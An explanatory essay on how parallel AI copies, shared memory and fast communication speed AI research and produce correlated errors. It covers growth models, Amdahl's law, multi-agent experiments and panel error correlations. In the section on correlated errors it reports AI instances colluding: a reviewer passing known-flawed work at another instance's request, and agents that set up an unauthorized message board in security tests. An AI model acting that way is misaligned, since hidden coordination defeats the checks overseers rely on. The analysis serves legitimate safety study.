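# Parallel copies, shared memory and fast communication in AI self-improvement, and the shared errors they bring

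## The three advantages and the idea of a correlated error

AI self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with or without people in the loop. In its complete form, which developers call recursive self-improvement, a system would design and build its own successor unaided. *When AI builds itself*, published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, says that this stage has not been reached and is "not inevitable". The partial form is already ordinary practice at Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026.

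AI systems that do research have three advantages over a human team, even if none of them is smarter than a person. One system can run as many copies, the copies can read and write a shared memory, and they can exchange findings in seconds. Each advantage should speed up research, but each also makes the researchers more alike or less independent. A research community catches many of its mistakes because its members differ and work separately.

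### Weights, context and instances

A trained language model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then determine how the model behaves. The model's context is the text and data in front of it while it works, including its instructions, the code it is reading, the results of its last experiment and any messages it has received. An instance, or copy, is one running session of the model. Most research instances run as agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus software that lets it plan a step, act through tools, observe the outcome and repeat.

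Instances of one model have identical weights and differ only in their contexts. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), explained that Claude could not have drifted since its launch because every server loads the same weights file, which never changes. Two instances with the same context may still produce different text, because the software usually picks each next word at random. But the weights set the odds of each word, and those odds are the same for every copy with the same context.

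A laboratory can create another instance of a model by loading its file on another machine, but it cannot copy a scientist. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, traced the difference to hardware. Digital computers run the same program identically on physically different machines, so what a model has learned is not lost when one machine fails. A system that exploits the quirks of its own hardware, as Hinton thinks a brain does, cannot transfer its knowledge directly. A younger system has to learn by imitating the older one's outputs, a process Hinton calls "slow and painful".

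### What each advantage adds

Parallel copies add labor. Training a second human expert takes years, but a second copy of an AI expert needs only the computation to run it and starts with everything the original learned in training. The research organization Forethought argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that soon after AI can do all of AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. OpenAI has already run about ten thousand agents for 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth external force, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira's *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). How much the extra labor speeds up progress depends on how well the work divides and how soon the easy improvements run out.

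Shared memory lets instances build on each other's work. What an instance works out in a session is lost when the session ends, unless it is saved outside the weights, for example in a code repository, a forum or a library of working procedures. With such a record, an instance that starts tomorrow can read what a thousand others tried today, including the kinds of failures that human researchers seldom publish.

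Fast communication lets agents use each other's results while the work is still going on. A human group may hear of a rival's negative result months later, at a conference. If an agent posts such a result, every other agent can drop that line of work within a minute.

Anthropic described a small experiment in which agents combined these abilities. It gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and left them to propose hypotheses, test them and share findings with agents working in parallel. The score was the share of the gap they closed between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The result did not carry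 over cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The experiment compared agents with people, so it did not measure the separate effects of copying, memory and communication.

### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its first well-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes in full. The argument requires only that one machine be capable enough, so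 it would still hold if nobody could copy that machine.

Later writers added numbers and speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished several ways a system might exceed human minds. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes a speed superintelligence as a system that does what a typical human mind can do but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser intellects that together far outperform any existing mind. Many copies of a merely good AI researcher could qualify. Bostrom thought collectives were strongest on problems whose parts can be worked on in parallel and verified independently, but copies may not be able to verify one another's work independently.

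Hinton argued in 2023 that thousands of identical digital agents can pool their knowledge. Each agent studies different data, and the agents then average the changes to their weights, so that every copy learns what any copy learned. At a panel hosted by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), Hinton said he had recently had an epiphany that such copyable minds might be better than brains. In *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, a transcript excerpt from CEOInterviews, he estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits.

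Hinton's figure applies to training, when weights are still changing. Agents doing research normally run on frozen weights and share their findings as text, code and data. A thousand-word message holds roughly fifty thousand bits, so matching one of Hinton's exchanges would take about twenty million messages. Agents can still share text far faster than humans publish, and people can read that text, whereas they cannot read averaged weight changes.

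### Correlated errors

Errors are correlated when several instances make them on the same cases more often than they would if the errors were independent. Suppose an author and a reviewer each misjudge 10% of claims. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on ten claims in a thousand. If they misjudge the same claims, both are wrong on a hundred in a thousand, and the reviewer catches none of the author's errors. The individual error rates are the same in both cases, so a laboratory can't work out from them alone how many errors the pair will miss.

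*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses a classical result, the Fréchet bounds, to mark out the range. Two checkers cannot share more errors than the better of them makes. They share fewer than the product of their error rates only if their errors tend to fall on different cases. Between those limits, for error rates p and q and a correlation ρ between the errors, the chance that both are wrong is

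pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

In the same study, pairs of models judged a fixed set of claims, and their errors had a correlation of 0.25. At that correlation, both models in the example are wrong on about 32 claims in a thousand, so the reviewer misses nearly a third of the author's mistakes, where an independent reviewer would miss a tenth. The study notes that the correlation may be higher when one model judges text another has written.

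Agents can come to share an error in three ways, and the remedies differ.

A *common cause* is something the agents shared before they began, such as the same weights or training data, that leads each to make the same mistake on its own. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives the example of one model writing code and another from the same family reviewing it with no outside specification. If neither recognizes a certain kind of bug, the reviewer passes it for the same reason the first model wrote it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a milder case from scientific reviewing. In that study, 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature*-family journals, and there were 28 recorded instances in which three AI reviewers made much the same criticisms of a paper. The criticisms may well have been right. The overlap does not prove that the reviewers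 also miss the same things, but reviewers who notice the same things probably do.

*Transmission* requires only one agent to make an error. Suppose an instance tests a new training method with a buggy script and records in shared memory that the method fails. Other instances read the entry and skip the method. They would have got the right answer if they had run the test themselves, but their agreement rests on a single faulty run.

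*Deliberate coordination* is agents acting together toward something their developers or users did not intend. For example, a reviewing instance might recognize a flaw and pass the work anyway because the authoring instance asked it to. This is an "error" only in a loose sense, because the reviewer judged the work correctly but the check still failed. Agents have coordinated against their developers' wishes in practice. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which agents in its internal security tests set up an unauthorized message board and worked together for days. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues use words like "colluding" to describe a pattern of behavior and its effects, without implying human-like intent. That usage is sensible because a check that agents have agreed to defeat is worthless whatever went on inside them.

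If every link between the agents were cut, errors from a common cause would remain, because each agent would still make them on its own. An error that would otherwise have spread would stay with the agent that made it. Most coordination would stop, although identical copies might sometimes still act together without messages, because each could predict what the others would do from its own behavior.

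*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier catalog of risks by the same Australian group, makes a similar distinction. Its "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs, is a common-cause failure. Its "cascading reliability failures" and "conformity bias" are forms of transmission. The catalog gives less attention to deliberate coordination because it mostly covers unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its model, makes the distinction in passing when it warns that because Claude operates at scale, its errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations". A common cause duplicates errors, and errors compound when later work incorporates an earlier mistake.

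Running parallel copies contributes most directly to the common cause, because every added instance has the same weights. Shared memory increases transmission, and it lets a mistake reach instances that start long after the instance that made it has stopped. Fast communication also increases transmission, because it leaves less time to catch a false claim before others act on it. Both fast communication and a memory that all agents can write to give agents the means to coordinate. Copying may also help them coordinate, if instances with the same weights tend to have the same goals.

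### Why research depends on independent checks

Replication and review catch an error only if the checker can be right where the author was wrong. A second laboratory that repeats an experiment with different equipment and habits has a fair chance of exposing a fault in the first. A second instance with the same weights has a good chance of catching a slip (an unlucky draw or a detail lost in a long context), but very little chance of catching an error caused by a blind spot in the weights. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) calls replication between AI systems of the same architecture "an echo".

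The same paper describes errors in human research as largely uncorrelated, which overstates how independent they are. Scientists in one field read the same textbooks and pick up the same statistical habits, and the paper mentions the replication crisis, in which shared assumptions had misled much of psychology and medicine. Those fields recovered because outsiders and later groups could repeat the work. Human and AI research therefore differ in degree, and the worry about AI research is that the researchers are more alike and also produce more results.

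Some checks do not depend on who carries them out. The paper proposes contact with nature as such a check, which in AI research often means training a model and measuring it. If the test is sound, a false idea will fail it no matter how many copies favored the idea. But tests can be flawed. The AI reviewers warned that one paper's test data might contain near-duplicates of its training data, which would have made the measurement misleading. Formal proof is a stricter check, though most research findings don't come with one. After the Navier–Stokes run, it took 17 hours to formalize and check the result in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof mechanically. People still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the mathematical claim.

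For the rest, review is scarce. Gusev and Bernal Neira set agents to work on theoretical problems in several sciences and had a fresh agent review every result. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked themselves, which is evidence against the most pessimistic expectations, but they estimated that a full review would take them months. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck there too, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Human engineers had written the code in that test, however. Claude now writes most of the code, so the reviewer is increasingly checking Claude's own work, and the test provides little evidence of how well it does that.

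A laboratory can make shared errors rarer by making each checker more accurate or by making the checkers fail on different cases. These two effects are easy to confuse. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* compared models' written verdicts with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes cut the share of false claims that both checkers accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. But the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts (0.28 against 0.25), so the gain came entirely from accuracy. Better models may bring more such gains, but every copy would still share the remaining blind spots.

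The thesis to test is that the features that speed up AI research also weaken the checks on it. If the effect is mild, shared errors make some of the checking redundant, and laboratories can restore independence by mixing models, keeping groups of agents apart for a while, or relying on tests that no model judges, though this slows research somewhat. If it is severe, shared errors build up faster than any practical check can remove them, and working faster only increases the amount of research that relies on them.

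## How parallel copies add research effort, and what limits them

A laboratory can copy an automated researcher, so the number it can run depends on its chips. Ten times as many researchers will rarely produce ten times as much research, though, and forecasts of AI self-improvement depend heavily on the size of the shortfall.

### From chips to researchers

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so when training ends, a developer can use the same chips to run many copies at once. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a frontier model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each writing about ten words a second. It expected that number to reach many millions within a few years.

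A rule of thumb explains why the number is so large. For each token (a word or part of a word), training takes about six operations per weight, while running the trained model takes about two. The training chips can therefore generate about three times as many tokens a second as they processed in training, whatever the size of the model. If a training run processes 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, or about 1.7 million a second, the same chips could generate about 5 million a second. That is enough for some 400,000 copies, each writing ten words (about 13 tokens) a second. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train, which lowers the figure, but larger models usually train on more tokens, which raises it.

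A running copy may do much less work than one human researcher, because the first systems to match experts might have to think for a very long time to do so. Forethought calculates that if a system needs thousands of seconds of processing to equal one second of expert thought, ten million copies do the work of a few thousand experts. Copies also use chips that their experiments need, so a laboratory that gave every chip to its automated researchers would have none left to test their ideas.

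### The growth model

Most forecasts of what this labor would achieve use a model that economists call semi-endogenous growth. As *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* notes, the researcher Tom Davidson and colleagues and the research organization Epoch AI both used it in 2025 to model the feedback loops behind an intelligence explosion. A common form is

g = δ × E^λ ÷ A^β.

Here g is the growth rate of AI software, E is the research effort going into it and δ is a constant. A is the level of the software, measured by how many AI copies of a given ability the same chips can run. If A doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware.

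The power λ (lambda) reflects the penalty for working in parallel. At a λ of 1, twice the researchers make twice the progress. Below 1, they make less than twice as much, because some duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The power β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β if effort stays the same.

Small differences in λ greatly change how much extra copies speed up research. With 100 times as many copies, progress is 100^0.5 = 10 times as fast if λ is 0.5, but only 100^0.3 ≈ 4 times as fast if λ is 0.3. A tenfold speedup at 0.3 would require more than 2,000 times as many copies.

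Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replaced every employee. The researchers guessed, with great uncertainty, that this 900-fold increase in labor would make progress between 2 and 20 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ between 0.10 and 0.44 in the growth model. These values reflect more than duplicated work, because the scenario let the supply of chips for experiments grow only at its usual rate, and most of the interviewees named the running time of experiments as the main constraint.

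It is unclear whether the penalty for adding copies would be larger or smaller than the penalty for adding people. A company that keeps hiring eventually takes on weaker researchers, whereas every copy of its best researcher would be equally good. But the copies would also start with the same ideas and habits, so they would be more likely to duplicate each other's work.

### When better software supplies more researchers

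While people do the research, E grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, E rises in proportion to A, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of copies the chips can run. Substituting A for E in the formula makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, because ideas become harder to find faster than the new copies can make up for.

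Forecasters usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. When research effort grows steadily, r is also the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

Forethought illustrated the threshold with an example that ignores the parallel penalty, in which an AI system writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two such systems. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, although physical limits would stop the process long before it got that far.

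Researchers can estimate r from past human research by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of the research workforce. Forethought cites an Epoch estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought raised its estimate to account for gains that such figures leave out, including new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run. It then lowered the estimate because past researchers had a growing supply of chips to experiment with, and arrived at a range of 0.5 to 2. Because that range includes values above and below 1, the historical record does not settle whether progress would accelerate.

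The historical comparison also gives only the ratio of λ to β. The immediate jump in pace when the copies arrive depends on λ alone, and λ also affects how quickly progress accelerates afterward. With an r of 3 and no parallel penalty, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before. With the same r and a λ of 0.5, it takes 79% as long, so progress still accelerates but much more gradually. Even if each doubling takes longer than the last, progress could be fast at first. Forethought calculates that at an r of 0.7, software that initially doubles in a month would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

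### Work that cannot be split

Work that must be done in sequence limits how much a laboratory can speed up a project by adding copies. Without such work, enough copies could reach any pace at any λ above zero. If 10% of a project must be done in sequence and n copies share the other 90% perfectly, the project takes 0.1 + 0.9/n of its original time, so it can't go more than ten times as fast however many copies are added. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

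| Increase in copies | Gain in pace at λ = 0.5 | Gain in pace at λ = 0.3 | Gain in pace with 10% unsplittable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 100 times | 10 | 4.0 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 times | 100 | 16 | 10.0 |

The project with an unsplittable part gains more than the one with a λ of 0.3 up to about 2,000 copies, but gains almost nothing after that. A small experiment could therefore make copying look very productive while showing little sign of a limit at higher numbers of copies.

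Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, measured a sequential bottleneck in automated research. Their system, AutoScientists, is a team of Claude agents that propose, criticize and run machine-learning experiments. The agents tried to improve the training of a small language model, and each experiment was a five-minute training run on one graphics processor (GPU). With the same team of agents, the average time per experiment fell from 9.7 minutes with one GPU to 6.4 with two and 4.4 with four, speed-ups of 1.52 and 2.18 times. By Amdahl's law, about 30% of the single-GPU time did not shrink as GPUs were added, which would limit the speed-up to a little over threefold, however many GPUs were used. The agents' reasoning accounted for much of that fixed time. Gao and colleagues think they could reduce the fixed time by letting each GPU start its next job as soon as it is free.

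The longest sequential step in AI research is the training run for a new frontier model, which can take months. Developers could shorten it by using some of their efficiency gains to train faster. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain in training efficiency lets a developer finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for improving the model. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay a software-driven intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

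Tasks that AI cannot do at all set a similar limit. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), if AI can do a share α of research tasks and human labor L has to do the rest, total research effort can never exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where σ, which is below 1, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If tasks cannot replace each other at all (σ = 0) and AI does 90% of them, the ceiling is ten times the human effort, exactly as in the calculation above. At a σ of 0.5 it is a hundred times.

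Economists disagree about how much such limits matter. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that weak links, the tasks that improve most slowly, restrain growth even after machines have taken over most other tasks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to explosive growth within six years. The two results are compatible because the maximum gain rises as AI does more of the tasks, so the dispute is about how long it will take to automate the last few percent. In the strictest case, going from 90% of tasks to 99% raises the maximum gain from ten times to a hundred.

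### Trammell's objection

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that there is a limit to how fast technology can advance, however many researchers work on it. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Better tools, such as a simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once, could shorten the process, but someone has to build them first.

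Trammell therefore adds a term to the growth model for "parallelization technology", the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. Effective research effort is either the labor and computing available or the amount that current parallelization technology can use, whichever is smaller. This is a harsher limit than a low λ. If a laboratory goes from 10,000 copies to a million, its pace still quadruples at a λ of 0.3. But if its tools can coordinate only 10,000 copies, the other 990,000 add nothing.

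What happens after automation then depends on how fast the tools improve:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual model holds.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

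Past data do not distinguish these cases. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than coordination has, so there is little historical evidence of what happens when researchers are plentiful but coordination is scarce. In Trammell's model, an explosion still requires an r above 1, but that is no longer enough.

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research does not divide perfectly. The first is the serial depth of experiments, since some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run takes advances such as faster chips. The second is coordination, since a million researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from each other's results and combine their work. Automated researchers have an advantage here because they can share code and experiment logs directly.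 Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together, after which the limit will rise only as fast as coordination tools improve.

Coordination is difficult partly because someone has to decide which ideas to pursue. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of interviews, two participants argued that AI systems can easily produce many ideas and that the harder problem is telling the good ones from the bad. Another said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are highly valuable. If so, more copies are more likely to produce a valuable idea, but they also produce more ideas for someone to evaluate.

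The ceiling could still be very high. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it "a strong assumption" that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect on progress. Trammell expects automation to accelerate innovation greatly in many fields. The objection is to forecasts that extend the power law indefinitely, especially those that predict explosive growth by a particular date.

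Trammell also proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger populations of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and recording how much each population achieves in a fixed period. Fixing the period separates the inefficiency of parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas over a long project. Researchers could then see at what size extra agents mostly duplicate work or interfere with each other, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

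### Whether more copies can stand in for smarter researchers

The growth model treats smarter software as equivalent to more software. Forethought counts a gain in ability as a doubling if it raises the system's total intellectual output as much as doubling its efficiency would. Critics doubt that this conversion works for systems much smarter than people. They argue that a few months into an intelligence explosion, the best AI researchers might make advances every month that no number of human-level researchers could make. For example, a system that had read and understood the whole internet might easily find many ideas that seem out of reach to everyone else. Data on human research teams would then be a poor guide to its progress.

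Davidson agrees that smarter researchers would probably drive most of the progress, but replies that small differences in ability can be converted into an equivalent number of researchers. Suppose that making every researcher one standard deviation more productive, or tripling their number, makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If each further standard deviation has the same effect, an improvement of nearly six standard deviations makes progress ten times as fast. In the model, this would count as roughly a 500-fold increase in copies, even if no number of average researchers could really make progress that fast.

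Davidson's model assumes that adding copies helps without limit, which Davidson concedes would not be true of literal copies. Davidson hopes this error roughly cancels the error of treating greater ability as a larger number of copies, since most of the "copies" late in the forecast stand for gains in ability. This defense is reasonable if extra ability keeps helping research at the same rate above the human range, but nobody has data from that range. Davidson's conversion rate is also uncertain. The median settings imply that ten times the effective training compute makes research four times as fast, but a check against other estimates gave a lower figure.

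*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* avoids the conversion by modeling the two kinds of progress separately. Greater efficiency supplies more automated labor, while greater capability raises the limit on what that labor can do. In some versions of the model, progress stalls if only one of them improves. Efficient copies are held up by tasks that only people can do, and highly capable systems that are too expensive to run in large numbers supply too little labor. Copying is therefore most valuable when the AI is also becoming more capable, and forecasts based only on the number of copies leave out much of the expected speed-up.

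### Evidence from teams of agents

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested adding agents that each had their own equipment. They built eight identical robot stations, each with two arms, a computer and a coding agent. The agents wrote and tested programs for controlling the robots, and could copy successful code from each other. Going from one station to eight cut the time to master pushing a T-shaped block into place from about five hours to two, and the time to master inserting pins into small holes from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Eight times the resources gave a little over twice the speed, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. Adding agents without extra robots would presumably have helped less.

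Overhead rose faster than speed. Agents in larger groups spent more of their time summarizing each other's work, so each robot stood idle for longer. Token use per minute grew roughly in proportion to group size up to four agents, then jumped at eight. A few ideas accounted for most of the progress. On the pin task, one change to the training method raised the success rate by 10.8 percentage points, while two later ones added about a point each. Extra agents can help find such an idea sooner, but once one agent has found it, the others gain nothing by searching for it.

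The test in AutoScientists is closer to Trammell's proposal because it includes language-model training and varies only team size. Gao and colleagues ran teams of 2, 4, 9 and 14 agents on three tasks.

| Task and measure | 2 agents | 4 agents | 9 agents | 14 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a drug blocks a heart channel (AUROC, higher is better) | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.867 | 0.843 |
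| Predicting how mutations affect the binding of the coronavirus spike protein (rank correlation, higher is better) | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.506 |
| Training a small language model (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9778 | 0.9777 | 0.9821 |

The largest team was never the best, and on the protein task results got steadily worse as the team grew. Most of these figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little. On the drug task, three runs with nine agents scored from 0.830 to 0.867, a spread wide enough to explain the gap between 9 and 14 agents. The declines on the other two tasks are probably real, because they are much larger than the variation between repeated nine-agent runs.

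Larger teams may still save time. On the language-model task, teams of two and nine agents reached the same quality, but Gao and colleagues project that if all agents had worked simultaneously, the team of nine would have needed about 8 rounds of work and the team of two about 26. Their experiment held experimental computing roughly constant, whereas Trammell's would hold time constant. Gao's experiment shows that extra agents did not improve results when computing was held roughly constant, but it did not test how much a laboratory could gain by adding agents and GPUs together.

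A team had an advantage over a single agent. On the same language-model task, nine agents needed 34 experiments to reach a score that a single agent reached in 65. But after 83 experiments, the single agent's score was indistinguishable from the team's final score. The difference was clearer when both started from a model that the team had already tuned. The team found seven further improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100 and never proposed the first of the seven. The team also used more tokens, so part of its advantage may come from thinking more per experiment.

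How a team divides the work affects what it finds. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements of three agents on a similar training task. In one, the agents worked separately and a coordinator tried to merge their successes. In the other, agents with different specialties took turns editing the same program before testing it. With five-minute training runs, the separate agents made seven improvements in 50 rounds and the specialists made three. But the separate agents could test up to four programs in a round, while the specialists normally tested one, so the comparison does not show that working separately made better use of computing.

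The separate agents also kept making the same improvement, round after round shrinking one component of the model from four times its reference width to three quarters of it. The specialists crashed more often, because each edit could break an earlier one, but they made more varied changes and sometimes altered several parts of the design together. The study used weaker models than today's best and a single consumer GPU, but it illustrates that parallel agents tend to duplicate each other's work when they don't communicate and tend to break what they're working on when they all edit the same thing.

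Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested larger groups, starting with a task that divides easily. In this task, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. For comparison, independent agents searched particular sections of the same projects. With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found almost 13 times as many flaws with about four times the tokens.

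Most of that advantage came from where the agents looked. About half of the group's findings were in parts of the projects that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the core code that both searched, the two approaches found a similar number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so each approach found many that the other missed. The group kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate throughout the run. Searching for flaws is about the best case for adding copies, because an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil the others' work.

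Building one product together was much harder. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, and repeated the test with five models. The share of the agents' proposed code changes that made it into the finished program fell as the groups grew, and fell steeply with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Groups of 80 agents using those models proposed 876 and 980 changes, but most conflicted with other changes or were abandoned. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, partly because the agents had poor taste in game design, so the test is a better measure of coordination than of useful output.

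Newer models handled the larger groups better. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but they kept almost entirely to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with substantial work on shared files. If Trammell is right that coordination sets the limit, these results suggest that new models can raise it within a few generations. But Sonnet 5 was not the most capable model in the test, so a laboratory cannot assume that a more capable model will also work well in large groups.

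## Why copies make the same mistakes

When copies make the same mistakes, they can do more harm than when they waste computing on duplicate work, because their agreement looks like confirmation. If nine instances check a result and all approve it, a laboratory may have learned little more than it would have from one.

A *monoculture* is a population of agents built on the same or very similar models, which makes them vulnerable to the same failures. The term comes from farming, where a field planted with a single variety yields well until it is hit by a disease the variety can't resist. Copies of one model are the extreme case because they share every weight. Models from different companies are less alike but still share many errors.

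### How many judges a panel is worth

Suppose nine judges vote on whether a claim is true, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time, because five or more judges have to err on the same claim. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the general result that if every judge votes independently and is right more often than not, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the panel grows.

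Now suppose that all nine judges fail together on 15% of claims. On the other 85%, they err independently about 6% of the time, so each judge is still wrong on 20% of claims overall. Almost all of the majority's errors now come from the 15% of claims where every judge fails. Nine judges therefore reduce the error rate only from 20% to 15%, and ninety would reduce it no further.

Statisticians describe this loss with an effective number, the number of independent judges that a correlated panel is worth. For N judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

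N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of N independent errors has variance σ²/N. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, the same as for a smaller panel of independent judges. N judges are worth N independent judges when ρ is 0 and only one when ρ is 1. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 a panel of any size is worth at most two independent judges. In the example above, the errors of the nine judges who fail together have a correlation of about 0.7, so those nine are worth about 1.4 independent judges.

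The formula applies to repeated judgments of the same question, not to copies that divide different tasks between them. If agents searching separate parts of a program for security flaws share a blind spot, they would all miss the same kind of flaw, but they would still cover far more code than one agent could. An effective number of 1.4 therefore means that a thousand copies endorsing the same finding provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent endorsements, not that they do only as much research as 1.4 scientists.

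Two panels with the same effective number can also have different majority error rates, because the number depends only on how errors correlate between pairs of judges.

### Measured correlations between models

Several studies from 2026 measured error correlations in panels of language models. The last column of the table gives 1/ρ, the maximum number of independent judges that a panel with error correlation ρ could match, however many judges it has.

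| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one small model (average of four models) | 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Ten small models, each from a different family | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Nine judges from seven model families | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 21 judge configurations from several families | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

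The figures for small models come from Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. In their main experiment, copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B bet against each other on which of two answers to a question was true. A market of ten copies picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. Going from 5 copies to 40 made no real difference. Begin and colleagues then measured correlations within and between four model families, and calculated what ten agents would be worth at each level of correlation. All four models had between 7 and 9 billion weights, far fewer than the models that do AI research. The questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, which probably brings out more shared error than most subjects would.

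Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested larger models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The nine judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02% for independent errors. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%.

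Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on three datasets of this kind. But the answer key was the majority vote of 100 people. If most people misread a sentence the same way, the key records their mistake as the right answer, and this method cannot detect the errors that people share most widely. So the true gap between people and models may be smaller.

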